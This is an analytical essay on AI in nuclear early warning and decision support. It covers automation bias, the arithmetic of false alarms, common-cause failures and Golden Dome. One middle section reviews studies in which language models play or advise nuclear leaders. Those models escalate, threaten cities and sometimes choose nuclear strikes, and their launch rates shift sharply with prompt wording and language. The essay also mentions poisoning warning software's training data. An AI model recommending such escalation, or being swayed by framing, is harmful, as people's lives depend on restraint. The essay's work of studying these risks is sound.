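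American agencies are already trying out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of it in assessments that support nuclear options. In China, information from AI tools used for conventional operations may reach nuclear commanders in few steps if the theatre command posts do handle both those operations and missile warning. There is no public account of how such information reaches nuclear decision makers in China or Russia.

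### Three senses of human control

American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese account of the leaders' September 2026 meeting, which affirmed that AI in general "must be kept under human control".

States do not agree on what human control means. Su and colleagues find that some may equate it with a human "in the loop", where nothing happens until a person approves, and others with a human "on the loop", where the system acts unless a person stops it. Neither term covers whether the person is in a position to judge well.

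"Human control" can mean three different things:

- A human authorises the launch. The weapons stay where they are unless a person with the proper authority gives the order.
- A human can check the evidence independently. Someone can reach information that the software has not already filtered, as officers did in 1979 when they contacted the satellite and radar stations.
- A human has time to refuse. This takes more than minutes on a clock, because a leader who expects to lose the country's missiles by waiting may not see refusal as a real choice.

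An imaginary case shows how a state can keep the first and lose the others. During a crisis, a fusion program reports with 97 per cent confidence that 200 missiles are heading for American silos. A general asks for confirmation, and a second display shows the same attack, but both displays draw on the same program. Nobody checks the radar readings separately. Aides reach the president in the sixteenth minute, and the president has to act by the twentieth to launch before the warheads arrive. A planning tool has prepared three strike options, and the president orders the middle one.

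A human authorised this launch, so the government could truthfully say it had kept human control. But no one checked the evidence independently, and the president had only four minutes to decide, when waiting seemed to mean losing the silos. An officer might have exposed the error by calling a radar station. The president could have waited if confident that the submarines would survive. Both changes would have improved human control without altering who had the authority to launch.

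The officer in Perimeter's bunker would face much the same problem, with authority to launch but perhaps no evidence beyond the system's own sensors.

Leaders can also have too little time to decide when the warning system uses no AI. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistani leaders had full authority over their weapons throughout. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

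Even a person with the time and data to check a machine's output may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output when other evidence should raise doubt. Trusting a tool that is usually right is reasonable until something contradicts it, but automation bias can lead an officer to accept a false alarm, or to trust a screen that shows no attack while another sensor shows a missile. A good record makes the bias worse, because users who have seen a tool be right 999 times have learned that checking is wasted effort and are badly prepared if it is wrong the next time. Horowitz argues that training and experience can reduce the problem, and armed forces have good reason to provide both.

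### Fewer false alarms and more time

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that tired or poorly trained people make mistakes, and good software might make fewer. If software cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier crisis example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and missed no more attacks than before, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

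Engineers could test part of this claim. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent trials in a row in which there was no attack and the software raised no alarm. Peacetime offers many chances to run such trials, but they would not show how the software performs when an enemy is jamming sensors and both sides are moving forces.

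Better pattern recognition might have prevented the false alarms caused by the Moon and the setting sun. It would have done less to prevent those of 1979 and 1980, which arose outside the sensors. In 1995, software that matched radar tracks to launch notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket, but only if someone had entered the notice that went astray.

AI could give leaders a little more time to decide. Software cannot detect a missile's plume before the engine starts, but it could shorten the few minutes that officers spend judging the signal. If it cut that time from three minutes to one, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders reason more carefully instead of relying on snap judgements.

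It is less clear whether the president would get those minutes. Cotton spoke of accelerating decisions, and a faster assessment can allow either more time to think or a faster launch. An opponent's use of AI may also cancel out the time gained. In a speech in August 2026, reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll warned that AI could help adversaries improve cyberattacks or choose targets faster, leaving less time for decisions.

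Predicting a launch before it happens could in principle give hours of warning. But launcher movements and unusual radio traffic can also mean that a frightened government is protecting its forces. A prediction is most useful to a government willing to act on it, perhaps by disabling the missiles first. Fear of such a strike would give the other side a reason to fire early.

### Errors, deception and trackable missiles

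Critics object that software cannot learn from events that have hardly ever happened. This objection is strongest against software that predicts intentions or recommends a response, since there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. It is weaker against software that detects launches. Horowitz argues that developers would have to train launch-detection algorithms on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. But warning satellites record missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles in war, so software could learn from real examples what a rocket plume looks like. It would still have no real examples of how a nuclear war begins, when an enemy may be blinding sensors and using decoys.

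People may also be unable to trace why a machine-learning system reached its conclusion. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on technology and security, warns that this could make leaders doubt the system in an emergency, the opposite of automation bias. Officers could find older computers just as baffling, but the changing numbers of June 1980 at least looked wrong. A trained program can make an error that looks reasonable and appears on every screen, and Kimball notes that AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

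An enemy might exploit such errors by corrupting the training data or feeding the software false signals. To fake a missile attack through the sensors alone, it would have to imitate both a hot plume and a moving radar echo. A nuclear power would also have little reason to make its opponent think an attack was coming, and more reason to hide a real launch or disguise its launchers, though a third party might want to cause a false alarm. Words and pictures are much easier to fake than physical signals, and Shanahan worries that fabricated video or audio of political and military leaders could distort judgement in a crisis. Deception may therefore be a greater danger to intelligence analysis than to missile detection.

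The last objection is that better tracking would make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Horowitz doubts that AI alone could do this, because an attacker has to find a launcher, pass on its position and strike before it moves. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, enough to escape a single warhead aimed at its old position. The attacker also has to hit nearly all the launchers. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average five would survive. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard to report a submarine's position in real time.

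These numbers make a disarming strike look very unattractive, but the country being tracked does not know that the success rate is 95 per cent. Its planners may fear that the rate is higher, or that missile defences would stop the five survivors. They could respond by building more missiles or adopting launch on warning, even if the tracking never worked well enough for an attack.

### Whether awareness of the faults makes leaders careful

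AI's faults might limit its use. Horowitz argues that commanders want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so knowing about the risks could make both more cautious. He says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to the American military adopting it.

He expects this caution to vary over time. Early enthusiasm can make people trust a tool more than its performance justifies, which encourages automation bias. Later, they may trust it too little because the tool has improved faster than its reputation. Too much doubt is also harmful. A leader might reject a correct finding that a satellite went silent because its battery failed, and remain afraid for no reason.

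Automation appeals most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate. The argument for caution is therefore more convincing for the United States, which has submarines at sea, than for a government that fears losing its leaders or most of its missiles in a first strike. Such a government may know that an automated system is dangerous and still prefer it to having no means of retaliation.

Caution also requires leaders to know that they are relying on AI. They are likely to notice a proposal to automate launch, which many people would have to approve, but much less likely to notice that a nuclear briefing includes a chatbot summary that passed through three offices first.

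## What experiments show about people and models in crises

Nobody outside government can observe a faulty AI summary reaching a nuclear commander, so researchers use games and surveys. In most of the games, the language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) plays the national leader or recommends what the leader should do, rather than summarising information.

### The King's College London games

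*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most widely quoted of these games, in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

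The commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) repeats the common claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The original paper uses the 95 per cent figure for two different things, neither of which is full nuclear war.

| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% (21 games) |
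| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% (20 games) |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95% (20 games) |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities | 76% (16 games) |

Full strategic war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, but the game's accident rule turned them into all-out attacks. Under this rule, a nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

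The 95 per cent is a share of games, not of the roughly 650 moves the models made. Payne counts 28 moves at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had ended every game with such a move, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all moves. The tactical count also seems to include every action ranked above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those are threats. A game could therefore count towards the 95 per cent without a nuclear explosion, or because of an accident.

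The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the stronger action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threatening cities gained a side little until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike could make later threats more effective. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, each side read that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". In Schelling's terms, this prompt put the probability of attack well above any reasonable threshold for striking first, so a model's decision to attack partly reflected what it had been told.

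The models behaved very differently under the same conditions, and the rules do not explain why. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level every time. Payne thinks its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for all of the change.

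None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. After the 28 nuclear strikes and threats at the tactical level or above, the other side chose a less severe action only four times. These results are suggestive, but 21 games is a small sample, and newer versions have replaced all three models.

### The same model under other rules

Earlier research had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations, and most models escalated, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some began arms races, a few of which ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

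A newer study by Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, was much larger and found far less nuclear use. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In the crisis scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, sometimes added sentences about the danger to the state, and asked each of eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

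Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the crisis questions. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31 per cent of the answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10 per cent when the United States was. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which some of the models' explanations mentioned, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by about four to eight percentage points.

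A model that was restrained in a crisis was not always cooperative in peacetime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A government that tested a model only on crises could therefore miss the model's effect on arms-race stability.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether language affects a model's decision to recommend a nuclear launch. Nine models advised an invented country on the last move of a ten-round game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, but it did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the decision 30 times in each of four languages and three situations.

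When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the English prompt but added an instruction about which language to reason in. The model launched 37 per cent of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent when told to reason in English. The English instruction is the more worrying of the two because it should have changed nothing in a session already in English, yet it more than doubled the launch rate.

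GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Reached the tactical level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
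| Touchent | Last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would not be meaningful. They do show that a model has no single, fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that one test could reveal.

### Experiments with people

Payne's King's College experiment tested models but no people. A New York Post headline said the models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", and AI Frontiers calls the headline accurate, but the comparison is with history, in which no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between major powers. Payne accepts that this record is short and may owe something to luck. The record also comes from real crises, while the models played a game that rewarded escalation.

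In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and change with the scenario. They also point out that the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

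People do use nuclear weapons in games. In wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published in 2023, military officers, officials and academics played through a tense crisis. Some groups had a secret cyber capability to attack the other side's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this capability launched a nuclear attack. The rules differed too much from those of the King's College games to compare rates, but the human baseline for such games is clearly not zero. The wargames are also more relevant to strategic stability than most of the model experiments, because they concern what people do when one side's command system is vulnerable.

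Schwartz and Horowitz ran three surveys in Britain to test their argument that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable. They questioned 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read another version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. In some cases Putin would make the final decision himself, and in others a computer would launch automatically.

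In the first survey, respondents who read about the computer put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat. About 20 per cent of them strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. Their text said that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". The later surveys left that phrase out, and the evidence across all three was somewhat inconsistent.

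The surveys suggest that a leader who wants to intimidate an opponent may gain something by automating a launch system. They do not show that the threat would work in a real crisis. Respondents faced no deadline and no risk to their country. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that much harder to establish, since a computer that can launch missiles by itself may look the same from outside as one that cannot.

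The public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely. Automation made no significant difference to the answers of the members of parliament. The survey included only 117 of them, so it could have missed a small effect, but it gives no reason to assume that politicians worry more about accidents than voters do.

Neither the surveys nor the wargames tested how officials decide whether to trust a computer's advice. Research on automation bias, including a 2024 paper by Horowitz and Kahn that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, comes closer. But people who defer to software in ordinary tasks might be more suspicious of a warning that nuclear missiles are coming, or they might be more relieved to have something to rely on.

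### From playing the leader to advising one

AI Frontiers argues that the model experiments study a situation that will not arise, because political leaders trust their own judgement and would neither let a machine make the most important decision of their lives nor follow its advice against their own views. This is probably right about a model making the decision in a president's place, but it is less convincing about advice, since software can shape a briefing before it reaches the leader. Jensen and colleagues give the same reason for their work.

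That reply justifies studying models, but the existing results are not relevant to every use of them. If an officer asks a model to summarise ten minutes of infrared and radar data, it might leave out a contradictory reading or describe a weak signal too confidently. We would learn almost nothing about those risks from testing how often the model threatens North Korea's neighbours. The right test would be to give it records with known errors and count how many it passes on. The games are more relevant to a model that drafts options for a leader, since a tool that readily suggests nuclear threats could put them on the list more often than a human staff would.

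The models' sensitivity to prompts is a reason to distrust any particular launch rate, but it also shows that their advice can be inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Two officers who typed in the same question could receive quite different advice without knowing it. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose somewhat randomly among likely answers. A military system could use a stricter setting, which would make the answers more consistent but not better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

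Fixed lists of options create another problem. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of questions and let the models reject every option, which the models did in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across the whole sample, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached. The original list had no separate option for asking for more information or contacting the other government privately.

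The lack of real stakes affects experiments with people as much as those with models. Officers in a wargame know they will go home afterwards, and Payne suggests that fear of nuclear war may be part of what restrains leaders. Neither kind of experiment can therefore estimate the chance of a real nuclear war. Both can still show whether changing one condition makes participants more or less willing to escalate, if everything else stays the same.

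### A test of the losses together

None of these studies varies treaty status, sensor loss and AI advice together, so there is little direct evidence for or against the claim that each loss makes the others more dangerous. An experiment that tests every combination of these conditions (a factorial design) could provide some.

The participants should be people with experience of military or government decisions. Each would act as a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a possible missile attack. The experiment would vary three things:

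- **Treaty status.** The briefing either includes recent inspections, an agreed warhead count and a ban on interfering with satellites, or gives only a wide estimate of the other side's forces and mentions no ban.
- **Sensors.** Either satellites and radars are both working, or the warning satellite has gone silent.
- **AI advice.** Participants either see only the sensor readings and a human officer's report, or also see a software assessment that an attack is probably under way.

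Two versions of each condition give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The alarm should be false in half of the sessions and real in the other half, because otherwise a participant could do well by always waiting. The software should be right in some sessions and wrong in others, at a rate the participants know. The researchers would record each participant's estimate of the chance of an attack, whether they asked to see the original data, and whether they waited, put forces on alert or launched.

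Suppose that, in the false-alarm sessions, 5 per cent of participants launch when the treaty is in force, both sensors work and there is no AI advice. Suppose also that losing the treaty, losing a sensor and adding misleading AI advice each double the odds of a launch. The odds start at 1 to 19, so one change raises them to 2 to 19, a launch rate of about 9.5 per cent, or 4.5 percentage points higher. Adding three such increases to the original 5 per cent gives about 19 per cent, but doubling the odds three times gives 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent.

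In this example, the changes together raise the danger by more than the sum of their separate increases, even though each still doubles the odds, as it would alone. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which effect they are testing for. A rate clearly above 19 per cent would show that the combined increase exceeds that sum, but only a rate clearly above 30 per cent would show that the changes strengthen one another's effect on the odds.

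The experiment would need about 420 participants for each of the eight combinations, or nearly 3,400 in the false-alarm sessions alone, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 19 and 30 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. There are not that many former missile-warning officers to recruit, so each expert could work through several combinations in random order, much as Schwartz and Horowitz showed every member of parliament both kinds of threat. The estimates of the chance of an attack would also help, because a number between 0 and 100 carries more information than a decision to launch or wait. A larger sample of the public could then show whether the pattern holds among people without military experience.

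## How the losses act on one another

There is no experiment on the combined losses, so the case that they make one another worse has to rest on mechanisms and arithmetic. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026), published the day New START expired, predicted that signals between nuclear powers would become harder to interpret as treaties lapsed and new technologies arrived. Testing that prediction requires tracing how the loss of one support makes another less effective.

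### Four links between the losses

**Inspections and estimates.** Inspections helped intelligence analysts find their errors. Analysts who rely on satellites have to estimate warhead loads from indirect signs, such as the vehicles that visit a silo. Software can search far more images than people can, but its developers need examples with known answers to train and test it, and inspections supplied some. Suppose a program marks a group of missiles as unchanged and is wrong about 30 per cent of them. Ten inspections of that group would have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of exposing at least one error. Without inspections, the program could repeat the mistake for years, and more images would make analysts more confident in the wrong result.

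Each side therefore depends more on satellites and software just as it has lost inspections, the best check on both. Austin Long told CFR that inspections had helped American intelligence agencies understand Russia's forces, and had helped the Russians understand America's. Michael Elliott added that experienced inspectors used to train their successors but no longer do. The loss of inspections takes effect slowly, though, and mostly influences what each side builds over several years.

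Without a ban on interfering with satellites, officers have less reason to assume that a silent satellite has simply failed. Just Security warns that a government could take interference with a satellite as a prelude to a wider conflict. But losing the ban can also make a silence less likely to mean a nuclear attack, because an enemy interferes more often for other reasons. In the earlier example of a satellite that goes silent in a crisis, nuclear attacks caused 5 silences in every 10,000 days, malfunctions caused 10, and attempts to protect conventional missiles caused another 10. Suppose that the ban had kept that last number down to 2. Hostile action would then have caused 7 of 17 silences (41 per cent), and nuclear attacks 5 of 17 (29 per cent). Without the ban, hostile action causes 15 of 25 silences (60 per cent), but nuclear attacks cause only 5 of 25 (20 per cent).

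Leaders who reasoned this way would blame the enemy more often but fear a nuclear attack less. The danger is in how they then respond. If they retaliate against the enemy's satellites, the enemy will also have to work out why its satellites have gone silent.

As nuclear forces grow and less is known about them, states have more reason to fear a disarming strike, which makes fast, automated warning more attractive. In the earlier full-load estimate, Russia's land-based missiles could threaten every American silo. The United States could respond by detecting an attack sooner and spending less time on checks, so that its missiles can leave their silos in time. Shanahan points out that even the perception that a state is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising, so one side's precaution can give the other a reason to do the same.

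Horowitz raises two points that weaken this link. A larger arsenal might reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI, since more of its missiles would survive an attack. The end of limits could then reassure the country that builds up while frightening its rival. Authoritarian leaders may also want automation because they do not trust their own soldiers to obey a launch order, and a new treaty would not remove that motive.

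**Notifications and unexplained events.** Until 2023 the United States and Russia exchanged about 2,000 New START notifications a year. If half came from Russia, American satellites noticed half of the events these described, and the notices explained 95 per cent of what the satellites saw, analysts would have had about 25 unexplained movements a year. Without the notices they would have about 500, or roughly ten a week. Officers who keep receiving computer alerts about harmless movements learn to ignore them in quiet times, but may see a pattern in the same alerts during a crisis.

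The two countries still notify each other of missile launches, so this link does not extend to the most dangerous kind of event. It also does not describe a recent loss between the United States and China, because they never exchanged such notices or accepted limits on each other's forces. The recent changes there are the growth of China's arsenal and its move towards launch on warning.

### Three checks on a false alarm

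A false alarm leads to a launch only if every check on it fails. Suppose there are three checks, and each fails independently of the others.

| Check | Chance of failure with supports intact | Chance of failure after the losses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second sensor of a different kind | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| Officers who compare the alarm with what they know of the other side's forces | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
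| A call to the other government | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
| All three fail | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.025 (1 in 40) | 250-fold |

The sensor became ten times as likely to fail, and the officers' check and the call each became five times as likely to fail. Together, these changes made it 250 times as likely (10 × 5 × 5) that all three checks would fail, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 250 in 10,000, an increase of 249. If only the sensor had weakened, the chance would have risen by 9 in 10,000. Weakening only the officers' check would have added 4, and so would weakening only the call. These separate increases add up to 17 in 10,000, far less than the combined increase.

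The example also shows why each loss makes the remaining supports more valuable. Repairing the sensor when the other two checks are sound lowers the chance of total failure from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. When the other two are weak, the same repair lowers it from 250 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000, which prevents 25 times as many failures.

All of this happens even though each loss in the table weakens only one check. The four links would increase the danger by letting one loss weaken several. If the end of inspections alone tripled the failure rates of both the officers' check and the call, the chance of total failure would rise ninefold.

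The weakened figures are probably too high for peacetime. American officers assessed 147 serious false alarms over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980, or about 98 a year. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 alarms got past all three checks, it would happen about once a century. If 1 in 40 did, it would happen two or three times a year, and nothing publicly known since February 2026 resembles that.

### When two checks fail for one reason

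Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In 2011 a tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant knocked out nearly all the emergency generators. If one generator had broken down on an ordinary day, the others could have replaced it, but they were all exposed to the same flood.

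A program that combines warning data can create the same problem. In the earlier peacetime example, each sensor had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and two independent alarms were about 91 per cent likely to be real. Suppose one such program processes the data from both sensors and causes 10 per cent of each sensor's false alarms. Whenever it makes this error, both displays show an attack.

Out of 100 million moments, 1,000 contain an attack, and both displays show about 980 of these. The program's error puts a false alarm on both displays in 1 of every 10,000 moments, or about 10,000 times in total. The sensors' other false alarms are still independent and coincide only about 81 times. Of the 11,061 double alarms, 980, or about 9 per cent, are real. An officer who thought the displays were independent would tell the president that an attack was 91 per cent likely.

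Even if the program caused only 1 per cent of the false alarms, a double alarm would be real less than half the time. In a crisis, when the starting chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, a double alarm would probably be real even if the program caused 10 per cent of the false alarms. But about one double alarm in eleven would be false, compared with one in a thousand if the sensors were independent.

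Officers could catch the error if they saw each sensor's reading separately, but checking takes time, and a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to allow less time for it.

People can also stop acting as an independent check on automated systems. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

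The breakdown in relations between Washington and Moscow has also weakened several of the supports of strategic stability. It ended the exchange of data, blocked a new treaty and made a direct clash more likely. Supports can therefore decline together without one causing another to decline.

### Complexity and tight coupling

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Perrow, explains how small failures can combine even when people are doing their jobs carefully. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to believe it had closed. Another instrument made the reactor appear to have too much water when it had too little, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water.

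Perrow thought two conditions made such accidents hard to prevent. One is complexity, in which parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can pause the process to work out what is wrong. Where both conditions hold, he argued, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however rarely. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design.

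Nuclear warning systems are complex enough that a safety measure can help cause a failure. The false alarm of June 1980 came from test messages that NORAD sent to check its communication lines. Launch on warning also makes the system tightly coupled, because a leader must decide within a missile's flight time, which officers cannot extend. Forces that can survive an attack loosen the coupling by allowing a leader to wait.

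Shanahan similarly worries that a minor error in one AI model could spread through connected systems and have a much larger effect on the advice that leaders receive. He adds that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so testing cannot rule this out.

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, since a believer can attribute any long period without an accident to luck. Other researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers, where crews carry out complex, fast operations with few serious accidents. Horowitz leaves the matter open. He argues that adding AI is inherently risky if luck prevented an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War, but that the risk may be manageable if planning and training can make AI systems safe to operate. The carrier comparison is not very reassuring, because carrier crews launch and land aircraft constantly and can learn from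 small mistakes. Warning officers can learn from exercises and false alarms, but they have no experience of a real nuclear attack.

### One satellite outage, with and without the supports

Satellite services can fail in a war for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyber operation disrupted Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network and cut off internet access across Ukraine. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, the European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the operation to Moscow.

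In a hypothetical war between Russia and NATO in the Baltic region, an American warning satellite that covers western Russia stops sending data at 2 a.m. Washington time. A power unit has failed, but nobody knows that yet.

Suppose first that all the supports are intact. Another satellite covers most of the same area, and radar crews report separately that they see no missiles. Three Russian missiles left their base two days earlier, but Russia had given notice that they were going to a repair plant. American inspectors visited that base last month. Officials in Washington ask Moscow whether it has interfered with the satellite, and Moscow denies it. The denial proves little by itself, but it fits everything else the Americans know. Forces stay at their existing alert level. By 9 a.m. a telescope has found the satellite intact but tumbling, which points to a malfunction.

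Suppose the same satellite fails after the supports have gone. No other satellite covers the gap because the replacement is late. A fusion program has already flagged the three missiles because there was no notification of where they were going, and it now rates attack preparations as likely. Russia has been jamming signals around the Baltic for weeks, so interference seems at least as plausible as a fault. Intelligence officials can give only a range for the number of Russian warheads, and at the top of that range Russia could destroy most of the American silos. Moscow denies interfering, but the Americans have little to check the denial against.

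At 3 a.m. the president orders bombers to disperse and submarines in port to put to sea. Russian commanders see the bombers leave but do not know why, and send more mobile missiles out of their bases. The American program had predicted this, so it raises its estimate of the danger. At 4:30 it reports a launch. The report is false, but there is no satellite data to disprove it, and radars could not yet detect the warheads even if the launch were real. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 to start with, this single alarm makes an attack as likely as not. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide.

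Probably nobody fires even then. The president can wait, because American submarines at sea would survive a real attack. But if arms control, early warning and nuclear command systems had been intact, the president would never have faced that decision.

A real outage might coincide with only one or two of these problems. Russia has also shown restraint under severe provocation. In the Global Challenges Foundation essay, the nuclear risk specialist Wilfred Wan recounts that Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Wan warns that the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

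### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, affects arms control, satellites and automation at once. Existing American defences are designed to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes the order's broader aim of defending against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The plan includes sensors and interceptors in orbit and a command system to connect them. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon aims for an initial capability in summer 2028 and the complete system in 2035.

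In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that one possible version of Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion. The two figures may describe different systems, since the budget office called its version "one illustrative approach" (Hussein, 2026). According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), most of the money would pay for 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together. That is 780 satellites for each missile, because an interceptor has to reach a missile while its engines are still burning and most of the satellites would be too far away.

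Ten missiles are a small part of what Russia or China could launch. The budget office concluded that the system could not fully counter a large attack from either country, and that its strategic effects would "hinge on an adversary's perception", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The system could matter much more after an American first strike, because if it can engage ten missiles, it might stop those from the five mobile launchers that survived in the earlier example.

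CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* finds that Chinese and Russian experts see the US missile defence project as a threat to their countries' ability to retaliate, even though they are unsure what the United States will build and doubt that it will work. The two governments made a similar complaint in a joint statement in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*. No treaty now limits such defences or the missiles that Russia could build to overcome them.

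Golden Dome would give an enemy a new reason to blind American satellites, including some that might also warn of a nuclear attack. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and that space-based interceptors would encourage them to respond in destabilising ways. Wohrer and Fayet (2026) add that the project served as a pretext for the American attempt to annex Greenland in January 2026, which strained relations with European allies. The United States has an early-warning radar in Greenland, so the attempt damaged an alliance on which its own warning system depends.

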